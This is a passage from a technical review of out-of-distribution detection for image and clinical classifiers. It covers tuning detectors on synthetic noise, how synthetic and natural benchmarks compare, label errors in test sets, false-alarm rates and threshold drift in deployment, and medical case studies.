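Liang and colleagues also chose the settings using Gaussian noise, which doesn't require the real test images, and tested them on five natural datasets. With one CIFAR-10 network, a DenseNet, the results on four of the datasets were the same as when they tuned on each dataset itself. On the fifth, the share of images accepted rose from 8.1% to 13.8%. With a wide residual network, this share rose on all five datasets, by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, but was still lower than with MSP.

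These reassuring results cover only CIFAR-10. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the best temperature was 1,000 for all five natural datasets but 1 for both Gaussian and uniform noise. Tuning on noise would have chosen the ordinary softmax, turning off temperature scaling, which is half of the method. *No True State-of-the-Art?* found that the best ε also depends on the network and how much data it was trained on. Without OOD samples to tune on, the paper set ε to 0.

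Noise can also be so easy to detect that many values of ε score perfectly on it, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. On the wide residual network, values of ε from 0.0005 to 0.0014 all reduced the share of noise accepted to 0.0%, although they gave different results on photographs.

Tuning on synthetic inputs does little harm if the detector isn't sensitive to the setting being tuned. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) tunes a detector that ignores a share p of the weights in a network's last layer. On ImageNet, tuning with Gaussian noise led to p = 0.7, at which the detector accepted 34.8% of natural unfamiliar images. It accepted 34.6% at the best value, p = 0.5, and only 40.3% even at p = 0.1.

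Detectors with more settings are at greater risk. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), Mondal, Xie and colleagues tuned five detectors on Gaussian noise, on slightly altered training images, and on familiar classes withheld from training. They altered the images with a one-step search that made the classifier's errors larger. The table shows the detectors' AUROCs for a CIFAR-100 classifier, averaged over six natural datasets.

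| Detector | Number of settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered images | Tuned on withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

All but the nearest-neighbour detector clip, remove or rescale features before computing a score. PLF does this with a flexible curve, and tuning on noise can fit that curve closely to the noise. On handwritten digits, PLF's AUROC was 51.8% when tuned on noise and 78.7% when tuned on withheld classes. It ranked last of the five detectors when all were tuned on noise, but second when they were tuned on withheld classes.

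Tuning a single setting on synthetic inputs can also give poor results. On ImageNet, when Mondal and colleagues tuned the nearest-neighbour detector on noise, its AUROC on photographs of species was 63.8%, compared with 86.0% when they tuned it on withheld classes. But noise was the best tuning data for ReAct on four of five ImageNet test sets.

Withholding classes requires retraining the network without them. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network for CIFAR-10, leaving out one to five classes at a time. Tuning on several kinds of synthetic input at once is a compromise that takes less computation. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) combines Gaussian and uniform noise with averages of two training images and images whose patches have been rearranged. The last two keep some natural structure, so they should be harder to detect than noise.

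The choice of tuning data also matters when choosing among natural datasets. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found that the results of both ODIN and Mahalanobis distance depended on which unfamiliar dataset was used for tuning, so replacing noise with a single set of photographs doesn't solve the problem.

### What is a noise test worth afterwards?

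After a network has trained on noise, testing it on noise generated the same way mainly checks whether the training worked. Using new random images doesn't make the test independent, because the network can learn what all images generated that way have in common. For unsmoothed noise, it only has to learn that neighbouring pixels differ more than they do in real images. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifier's 100% AUROC is this kind of result, and so is the success of retraining on fooling images when the test images come from the same search.

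Tuning usually leaks less information than training. A choice between 210 combinations of settings can carry at most about 7.7 bits about the tuning images, while a network has millions of adjustable weights. But tuning even two settings can make the result on noise look unusually good. With the DenseNet for CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 Gaussian noise images and tested it on more of the same kind. The share of noise images accepted fell from 95.4% with MSP to 0.2% with ODIN. On resized Tiny ImageNet photographs, where they also tuned on the test source, the share accepted fell only from 82.2% to 44.3%. It would be unfair to compare the noise result with that of a detector nobody had tuned on noise.

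Testing on a different kind of noise helps only if the noise differs in a relevant way. Hendrycks and colleagues used uniform noise, among other synthetic images, to choose λ, and Gaussian noise in the final test. The two have different colour values, but in both, each pixel is independent of its neighbours. Blobs, stripes and plain colours test a detector developed with either kind of noise better, because most of their neighbouring pixels are alike.

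Generated outliers can leak information about the test set even if the user has never looked at it, because a diffusion model trained on web pictures may produce the same kinds of object that appear there. Hendrycks and colleagues could remove overlapping images from a photo collection, but a generator's output also needs checking for overlapping content. Development choices can also leak information. Li and colleagues compared different numbers of synthetic pictures and different training procedures on the same four datasets they used for their main results. If they used those comparisons to choose the final version, its results are somewhat optimistic.

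A failure is still informative in all these cases, because a detector that accepts the noise used to train or tune it has a fault in its training, score or threshold. The test is also useful after each change to the system, for instance to check that further training on new photographs hasn't undone the network's low confidence on noise.

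## Do results on synthetic inputs predict results on natural ones?

Noise is much easier to produce than a checked set of photographs, but published comparisons conflict on whether detectors that do well on one also do well on the other. On one industrial dataset, detectors rank in nearly the same order on both. On ImageNet, several of the detection scores that work best on photographs fail on black or striped images. Even where the order is roughly the same, detectors' error rates on the two kinds of test can differ widely.

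### Sixty-four classes of checked photographs

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean test set for ImageNet classifiers, with photographs sorted into 64 classes, more than half of them species of living things. They computed FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar images accepted) for each class and averaged the results. The best detector was Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained ViT.

This combination had rejected every image in the seven unit tests shown earlier. But it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often classified as sea lions, and 91% of the cat-faced spiders, which it classified as barn spiders. Most people would also struggle to tell those pairs apart. They would do better on the foods, but the detector accepted 84% of the doughnuts (often classified as bagels), 73% of the chicken quesadillas and 69% of the spaghetti bolognese.

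A network will learn to distinguish fur seals from sea lions if its training requires it, but the thousand standard ImageNet classes don't require it. A ViT trained on ImageNet-21k, whose classes include fur seals, classified 92% of the fur seal photographs correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

The scores that did well on these photographs were often the ones that failed on simple images. Relative Mahalanobis distance was the best or nearly the best score on the photographs for most of the networks, but it also failed several unit tests on most of them. CLIP classifiers that compare images with class names did well on the unit tests but worse on photographs than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Cosine similarity did fairly well on both, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

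Results on the unit tests and on photographs agreed better when only the network changed and the score stayed the same. Bitterwolf and colleagues applied relative Mahalanobis distance to several ViTs that were trained differently, and the one that did best on photographs was also the only one that passed all the unit tests. The comparison is small, but it suggests that unit tests may be more useful for choosing between networks than between scores.

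### An industrial dataset where the rankings agree

In the sorting-machine study, Krumpl and colleagues used four classification tasks and two kinds of network. The near OOD images show other foods, and many of the synthetic images imitate camera failures or corrupted data. The table gives results for six of the 22 detectors, with ranks in brackets. GRAM compares the correlations between an image's features in many layers with those in the training data. ATS uses the activations of intermediate layers to adjust the softmax temperature for each image, and RankFeat removes the strongest component of the features.

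| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, synthetic | Near accepted | Synthetic accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.1% (1) | 99.9% (1) | 35.7% | 0.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.3% (4) | 94.0% (4) | 43.8% | 20.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 82.3% (7) | 89.7% (6) | 48.2% | 23.7% |
| MSP | 79.9% (11) | 77.7% (13) | 68.8% | 62.4% |
| ATS | 76.4% (18) | 95.6% (3) | 66.3% | 13.1% |
| RankFeat | 50.5% (22) | 36.1% (22) | 92.4% | 93.8% |

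Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the 22 detectors' AUROCs on near images and on synthetic images is 0.82, or 0.95 without ATS. GRAM was the best detector on the synthetic images and also on unfamiliar foods.

The correlation doesn't show how large the errors are, though. GRAM accepted almost no synthetic images but more than a third of the unfamiliar foods. With one network trained to sort almonds, it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, which people would easily tell from almonds. A developer who chose ATS for its good results on synthetic images would have got one of the weaker detectors for foods.

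These figures average over networks, tasks and kinds of synthetic image, so they can hide failures like the ones on black images. Some of the synthetic images are also fairly realistic. For example, swapping the colour channels of a photograph leaves its shapes intact, and Krumpl and colleagues found that such images stayed close to the familiar ones in feature space.

### The ranking on one natural dataset may not hold on another

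Knowing how well natural tests predict one another helps in judging whether noise is to blame for a poor prediction. OpenOOD v1.5 includes a benchmark with 200 ImageNet classes, and *BootOOD* (2025) lists results for many detectors on it. The next table shows the results for five of these detectors beside the industrial results. KL matching compares an input's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class.

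| Detector | Industrial, near | Industrial, synthetic | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.1% | 99.9% | 67.7% | 71.2% |
| ODIN | 83.8% | 84.5% | 80.3% | 91.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 82.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 74.7% |
| KL matching | 76.5% | 78.7% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| RankFeat | 50.5% | 36.1% | 51.0% | 53.9% |

GRAM leads on unfamiliar foods but is 13 points behind KL matching on near ImageNet images. For these detectors, results on the synthetic industrial images predict results on the natural industrial ones better than results on one natural benchmark predict results on the other. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The sorting machine photographs single objects against a constant blue background, which gives compact, regular features that suit distance scores, while ImageNet photographs vary much more.

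How the network is trained also matters. In a separate study of 56 differently trained copies of one ImageNet network, Krumpl and colleagues measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUROC. The group of test images (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34%. The pairing of copy and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either the copy or the detector alone.

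In all four groups, including the synthetic one, average detection generally improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard training method, and then declined slightly as more elaborate training raised accuracy further. Both trends were weak, with rank correlations of 0.38 and −0.08.

The best detector can also depend on how unfamiliar the inputs are. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* sorts natural test sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space. With convolutional networks, scores based on the top class's lead over the others did best on near sets, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. If the trend continues beyond natural images, testing on noise would favour the geometric scores,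 which could mislead someone whose system will mostly receive near OOD inputs.

### Five kinds of unfamiliar image

*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduced BROAD, a benchmark that tests ImageNet detectors on new classes, deliberate attacks, corrupted photographs, generated pictures and photographs that show two known classes at once. The generated pictures, labelled "synthetic" in the benchmark, are realistic images of known classes from two generative models. The corrupted photographs, some covered in strong Gaussian noise, are closer to the synthetic inputs discussed here, although they still show a known class.

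These are AUROCs for a ViT. DICE keeps only the most important weights of the last layer.

| Detector | New classes | Corrupted | Generated | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 83.3% | 69.0% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2% | 95.6% | 72.5% | 26.1% |
| ViM | 95.8% | 79.8% | 61.0% | 68.5% |
| MSP | 90.6% | 78.6% | 64.8% | 71.9% |
| DICE | 55.7% | 86.7% | 77.8% | 61.2% |
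| Combination of eight scores | 95.0% | 92.8% | 78.5% | 73.3% |

DICE was the second-best of the 17 existing detectors on corrupted photographs but barely better than guessing on new classes. Across all 17, the rank correlation between performance on new classes and performance on corrupted photographs is only 0.30 with the ViT and 0.55 with a ResNet-50. Agreement is much weaker than on the industrial images, perhaps because the corrupted photographs still contain the objects that the classifier was trained to recognize.

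The last row shows an attempt to avoid the choice. Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted a density model to eight scores computed on familiar photographs, then flagged any image whose combination of scores was improbable. This can catch an image whose scores are each ordinary but unusual in combination. On the ViT, the method's AUROC averaged 84.4% over the five kinds of image, compared with 77.6% for the best single detector.

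### Faulty answers in natural test sets

Synthetic and natural tests can also disagree because of errors in the natural test. More than half of the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled from two popular test sets, Places and Species, showed a known ImageNet class. Errors on this scale can reverse a ranking of detectors.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and 570 of them show a known class, often in the background. A strong detector accepts 95% of those 570 and only 10% of the 430 images that really are unfamiliar (the detectors' rates are invented). A weak detector misses many of the background objects, so it accepts 60% of the 570, along with 30% of the 430.

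| Detector | Known class, accepted | Unfamiliar, accepted | Measured FPR95 | True FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 542 | 43 | 58% | 10% |
| Weak | 342 | 129 | 47% | 30% |

The weak detector appears 11 points better, although it makes three times as many real errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox in front of some oranges. A ViT confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the animal a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector rejected the image, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

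Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance by 33.2 points and that of MSP by 25.6 points, so the original sample had also understated the difference between them. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species came from images that contained a known class.

Later work confirms the problem but also shows that clean photographs can be extremely hard for detectors. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), cleaning eleven natural test sets lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. The paper also introduces a set of unfamiliar images found in ImageNet's own validation data, and the best pairing of network and detector accepted 64.4% of them as familiar. One network had an average FPR95 of 21.2% on the other datasets, with the best detector for each, but reached 65.0% on this set.

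Noise images contain no overlooked objects from the training classes, such as oranges, so the results of a synthetic test are certain but apply only to a narrow kind of input. A natural test set measures something closer to what users care about, but if some of its images do contain such objects, some of its results will be wrong.

### Test images built from the training data

Synthetic test images can resemble photographs instead of noise. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a generator to make images that look like the training photographs but belong to none of the known classes. Its training also rewarded visual similarity to real photographs and conflicting predictions from a group of trained classifiers.

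The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the classifiers' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two classifiers each assign probability 1 to a different class, the averaged prediction is split evenly between the two classes and has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The separate predictions have an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both classifiers split their probability evenly between the same two classes, both terms are 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues kept images that scored between 0.4 and 0.8. These images look like patches of a known object in the wrong places.

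They tested six ImageNet networks on these images and on four conventional sets of photographs, and report that the order of performance was broadly the same on all five sets. In their figures, the detectors rank in exactly the same order on every set for each network. With MSP as the score, the networks also rank in nearly the same order on each set, with ViT-L/16 always first and the two convolutional networks always in the last two places.

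The agreement is impressive, but less surprising given how similar most of the detectors are. Four of them (MSP, entropy, the largest logit and a close variant of it) use one network's output, and the fifth averages the outputs of five networks. Mahalanobis distance appears only with the two convolutional networks, where it always ranks last. The study therefore didn't compare output scores with distance scores on modern networks, which is the comparison that caused most of the trouble for Bitterwolf and colleagues.

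The conventional sets are also an imperfect standard. One of the four is Species, and in two of the others, ImageNet-O and Textures, Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in 20.2% and 25.6% of the images they inspected. Mukhoti and colleagues state that their conclusion assumes such benchmarks reflect real-world performance. Their method is still a promising way to test a classifier for which no natural OOD set exists, such as one for an unusual kind of medical scan. But their evidence only supports using synthetic images that closely imitate the training data, which excludes random noise.

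### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

All these comparisons assume that a good enough score would solve the problem. Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that it wouldn't. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A classifier trains only to tell its known classes apart, so it needn't represent what distinguishes those classes from everything else.
2. Feature distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, but an unfamiliar input can have ordinary features.
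3. Confidence measures how clearly one known class beats the others, but a familiar input can be ambiguous and an unfamiliar one can fit a single class well.
4. Detectors based on either quantity will therefore make errors that a better formula can't remove.

The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those three classes, but when Li and colleagues plotted the two main directions of its feature space, the dog images overlapped almost entirely with the cat images. This explains why Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7% on the dogs.

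To see how common this is in larger networks, they trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet classifiers. The oracle is a linear classifier that uses the original network's features and learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has such examples, so the oracle's errors on new images indicate how much information the features lack. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other ImageNet classes, even the oracles couldn't cleanly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

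Real detectors did much worse than the oracles, and Li and colleagues traced much of the gap to irrelevant features. Reducing the features to between 32 and 256 main directions, with the number chosen to work best on the unfamiliar images, raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. In an invented example where Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 75%, the reduced version 86% and the oracle 90%, missing information accounts for 10 points of error, irrelevant features for 11 and other causes for 4.

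This correction isn't available in practice, because the best directions depend on the unfamiliar images. The 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

Confidence-based scores can fail on familiar images that make a classifier uncertain, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show several known classes. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of confidence-based scores was about 60%. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar effect in their 56 networks. On average, MSP separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified photographs with an AUROC of 91%, but from misclassified photographs with only 68%. For GRAM, both figures were 90%.

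BROAD treats photographs with two known classes as out of distribution, so it counts the same uncertainty as a success. The two studies label ambiguous inputs differently, but both show that the score responds to ambiguity.

Some examples of confident mistakes are less convincing. Li and colleagues report that confidence scores did no better than chance on the "striped" class of the Textures dataset. But Bitterwolf and colleagues noticed that images in this class often show zebra stripes, and zebras are an ImageNet class, so some of the confidence was probably justified. In a text experiment, a classifier for the MultiNLI inference dataset accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, another inference dataset. The SNLI examples come from a different source but have the same three possible labels, so accepting them is correct under the class-based definition.

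### Remedies that leave the problem in place

Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies, including adding a class for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the added class. It recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unfamiliar, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to porcupines or keyboards.

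Results improved only slowly as networks got larger. With the largest model tested, a ViT pretrained on a huge collection of web images, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%, and the best real detector still did much worse than the oracle.

Density models seem to address the question more directly. But the probability that an input came from somewhere else depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID),

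and a density model supplies only the lower half. In a simple example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The numbers 2 and −2 are equally probable under the familiar curve. If both sources are equally common, however, an input of 2 has an 88% chance of being unfamiliar and an input of −2 has a 0.25% chance.

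Improving the model of the familiar data can make detection worse. A perfect density model of the familiar numbers flags numbers in both tails and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, assigns lower probability to larger numbers throughout the data's range and reaches 92.1%.

### The best reply

In reply, the same ratio depends on p(x | OOD), which nobody knows before a system is in use, so every detector has to rely on a substitute, including any designed to answer the "right" question. Confidence and distance can still be good substitutes. How well they work is an empirical question, and on some natural tests they work very well. Mahalanobis distance on a ViT reached an AUROC of 97.4% on BROAD's new classes, although no part of its training was aimed at detecting them.

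The oracle results also leave more room for improvement than Li and colleagues' word "irreducible" suggests. Their oracle is limited to a flat boundary in feature space, so a score with a curved boundary, such as nearest-neighbour distance, could in principle beat it. Scores such as GRAM use earlier layers, which may contain information that the last features lack. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes, which can lead a network to represent more than its final task requires.

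It also seems at least partly possible to choose a suitable detector without unfamiliar examples. *A Systematic Analysis* describes a program that takes eight measurements of a trained classifier's features and weights, such as how tightly each class clusters, and predicts which detectors will be competitive. The program learned from one type of convolutional network and then chose detectors for another. Its shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single detector. This reduction depends on the user picking the best detector on each shortlist, so the practical gain may be smaller.

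This reply supports the claim that detectors are useful for some kinds of unfamiliar input, but not that a single detector could work on all of them. It also doesn't solve the problem of the dogs, whose features actually coincided with those of cats.

### Why success on noise doesn't settle it

Li and colleagues claim that some unfamiliar inputs have the same features as familiar ones or get equally confident predictions. A detector's perfect score on noise doesn't contradict this claim, because it only shows that noise isn't one of those inputs.

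Suppose the network that classifies aeroplanes, cats and trucks has one feature that responds to fur and another that responds to sharp edges. Cats and dogs both score about 8 on fur and 1 on edges, while noise images score 0 on fur and 30 on edges. A distance detector will reject every noise image but accept nearly every dog.

The experiments with main directions support the same conclusion for real networks. If the directions that separate one set of photographs from ImageNet make detection worse on another set, we have little reason to expect the directions that separate noise to help with fur seals. Improvements on photographs can also fail to carry over to other kinds of images. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about other photographs, it got better at detecting most new classes but not handwritten digits, which look very different from all of those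 photographs.

Failure on noise doesn't confirm the argument either. Normalizing the feature vectors fixed many of the unit-test failures of Mahalanobis distance. In those cases, the network's features still contained the information that distinguished the synthetic images, but the original score used it poorly.

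## What does a synthetic test leave unknown about deployment?

In a synthetic test, the evaluator decides how many unfamiliar inputs to include and knows which ones they are, but neither is true once a system is in use. A detector that passes every synthetic test may still raise too many false alarms, lose its calibration as ordinary data change, or flag inputs that the classifier handles well.

### How rare are unfamiliar inputs?

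Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Its detector catches all 100 unfamiliar inputs but also flags 5% of the 99,900 familiar ones. That makes 4,995 false alarms, or about 50 for each unfamiliar input caught.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, gives the general formula. If a share π of inputs is unfamiliar and the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the familiar ones, then

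share of alarms that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table shows this share for a detector that catches every unfamiliar input (d = 1).

| Familiar inputs flagged | Half of inputs unfamiliar | 1 in 100 unfamiliar | 1 in 1,000 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 17% | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on π, so they are the same in all three columns. But π can affect which detector is preferable. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a combination of several detectors had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate of a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the combination's alarms would be true, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

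Adding synthetic inputs doesn't improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate, because that rate depends only on familiar inputs. A low rate takes a lot of familiar data to measure accurately. If a detector flags 10 of 10,000 held-out familiar inputs, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%.

### Does the threshold still hold?

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that familiar data are enough to set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. The rate holds only if later familiar inputs come from the same source as those data.

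Even a small departure from this condition matters. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on training data in 96 settings, covering images, text and documents. The rate on familiar test data averaged 19.4%. In the example above, a similar increase would raise the number of false alarms per true alarm from 50 to 97. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave the intended 10%, so developers should set aside some familiar data for setting thresholds.

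Setting a threshold on held-out data doesn't protect against later changes in the inputs. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) chose a threshold for a CIFAR-100 classifier so that at most 15% of the accepted images would be misclassified. The limit held on new images from the same source but began to fail when they corrupted the images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same weakness in two earlier studies of systems that locate objects on the road. Both studies set their thresholds on ordinary validation data, and neither could guarantee a limit on missed objects when the thresholds were applied to fog or to another dataset.

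Even the number format can affect a detector. Jaeger and colleagues used MSP to separate a CIFAR-10 classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers. At lower precision, many confidences round to exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank them. A system that runs at lower precision in deployment than in the original test therefore needs to be tested again at that precision.

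Balachandran proved that adjusting the threshold on live data can only help up to a limit if nobody labels the data. Suppose a detector may flag at most 10% of familiar inputs. Of 1,000 live inputs, 950 are familiar and 50 are unfamiliar, and the unfamiliar ones look exactly like the 95 most unusual familiar ones. The detector can't tell these 145 inputs apart. But the same 1,000 inputs could also all be familiar, after a harmless drift that made unusual ones more common, and then the detector may flag only 100. Without labels, it can't distinguish the two cases and has to behave the same way in both, so on average it can catch at most 100/145, or 69%, of the unfamiliar inputs.

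Some detectors also store the most unusual live inputs as examples of unfamiliar data. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of the stored examples are in fact familiar, which makes further mistakes more likely. Balachandran tested this with streams in which 1% of inputs were unfamiliar and arrived in bursts. Familiar inputs soon made up at least 90% of the stored examples in a typical run, and AUROC fell in all 96 settings, by up to 41 points. *ASAT* (2025) avoids the problem of unlabelled data, but it needs people to label inputs during use so that it can update both the score and the threshold.

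### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Users usually want to know whether an answer is wrong, and unfamiliarity is only an indirect sign of that. A classifier may recognise a dog in an unfamiliar style of drawing and misclassify an ordinary photograph of one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that monitors should be judged by how well they discard incorrect predictions, and found that comparing monitors on OOD detection doesn't identify the best one for this. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard and notes that classifiers usually get some inputs wrong even in their training data.

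*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) sorts inputs into three groups. An input is "correctly trusted" if the system accepts it and classifies it correctly, "wrongly trusted" if the system accepts but misclassifies it, and "alerted" if the system sends it for review. In an invented example, a classifier classifies 800 of 1,000 unfamiliar inputs correctly and 200 incorrectly.

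| Detector | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Wrongly trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 650 | 50 | 150 |
| B | 150 | 150 | 50 |

Detector A catches 70% of the unfamiliar inputs and detector B catches 30%, but B lets through a third as many errors as A and requires fewer than half as many reviews.

Jaeger and colleagues measured this on real classifiers. They ranked the test images by a confidence score, calculated the error rate among the accepted images at each threshold, and averaged those rates. For example, if four images, ranked from most to least confident, are classified right, right, wrong and right, the error rates for accepting the top one, two, three and four are 0%, 0%, 33% and 25%, which average about 15%. Ranking the wrong one last would lower the average to about 6%.

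The table gives their results for a ViT. Images of new classes always count as errors, because the classifier has no correct label for them.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet groups, same source | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet groups, new subtypes of known classes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet photographs added | 20.8% | 18.5% |
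| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs added | 5.3% | 4.9% |

Mahalanobis distance did better only when the test included new classes. No method in the study consistently beat simple scores based on softmax probabilities, and methods designed for OOD detection led mainly on new classes very different from the known ones. Random noise is an extreme case of such inputs, so a noise test could favour a detector that is worse at catching ordinary mistakes.

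This mostly still holds for newer detectors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* also found that simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassified images, for both convolutional networks and ViTs.

An alarm about a whole batch of inputs has the same ambiguity. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for two chest X-ray classifiers on ten kinds of image change, each at three strengths. The monitors compared batches of 200 images. Monitors based on feature vectors raised an alarm for 97% of the changes, and those based on logits did so for 52%.

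They then altered the feature vectors only in directions that the last layer ignores. With 1,024 features and five outputs, there are 1,019 such directions. This didn't change the classifiers' answers, but the feature monitors raised an alarm in all six tests and the logit monitors in none. Which signal is better depends on the purpose. Output-based signals were better at predicting increases in the error of the probabilities, while a feature-based signal was best at predicting how much worse the classifiers would rank patients.

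### Medical records

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) compared synthetic and natural tests on intensive care records. The models used 588 features from a patient's first 48 hours to predict death in hospital. For the synthetic test, the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and repeated this with 100 different features.

Most of the models became more confident as the values became more extreme. Their AUROC for detecting the altered records fell well below 50%, as expected from the theorem on ReLU networks. Two density models, one of them an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it), detected the scaled values much better. Two unusual kinds of neural network also did comparatively well.

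For a natural test, they left groups of patients out of the training data and used them as unfamiliar inputs. The groups differed in age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission. No method reliably detected any group except newborns, not even the density models that had done well on scaled values.

The next table compares out-of-distribution detection with prediction quality for models trained on records from one Boston hospital. It leaves out one model that predicted poorly throughout.

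| Patients | Detected as unfamiliar? | AUROC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | – | 84–85% |
| Newborns | Yes | 34–47% |
| Emergency admissions | Barely | 71–75% |
| Patients from other US hospitals | Mainly by density models | 86–88% |

The models' predictions for newborns were worse than guessing, so an alarm would have been useful. Predictions for emergency patients also got worse, without a reliable warning. Emergency admissions made up 87% of the records, so excluding them left much less training data, which may explain part of the decline. Patients from other hospitals were clearly different, but the models predicted their outcomes just as well, so flagging all of them would have discarded good predictions.

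### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on classifiers for cells in tissue samples, instruments in gallbladder surgery and brain scans. The near OOD images included other types of cancer, other operations and brains damaged by strokes. On these images, the average AUROC was 53% for MSP and 81% for ViM. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, MSP accepted 92% of the unfamiliar ones and ViM accepted 49%.

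A detector could look much better when tested on far OOD images than on near OOD ones. On tissue samples, MSP's AUROC was 81% for far OOD images, which came from different medical uses, but only 56% for near OOD images. Results on everyday photographs were also a poor guide to results on medical images. Scores based on features tended to do better on medical images, while scores based on logits or probabilities did better on ImageNet.

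The best detector combined Mahalanobis distances from many layers and had an average AUROC of 96% on the near images. But it used examples of unfamiliar images to weight the layers, and it seemed to respond largely to differences in equipment. It separated tissue from another species almost perfectly when the scanner and institution had also changed, but did much worse when only the cell type changed.

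The surgery classifier also gave some confident wrong answers. Its average confidence in the label "grasper" was 79% on familiar frames but 94% on frames of robotic surgery on pigs. The unfamiliar instruments had features close to those of graspers, the kind of overlap Li and colleagues warn about.

### A monitor in routine use

*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used at the Mayo Clinic to detect leukaemia cells that remain after treatment. A neural network classifies the cells in each sample, and a technologist reviews the result. A separate monitor compresses and reconstructs the measurements, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is more than three standard deviations from the average for the training data.

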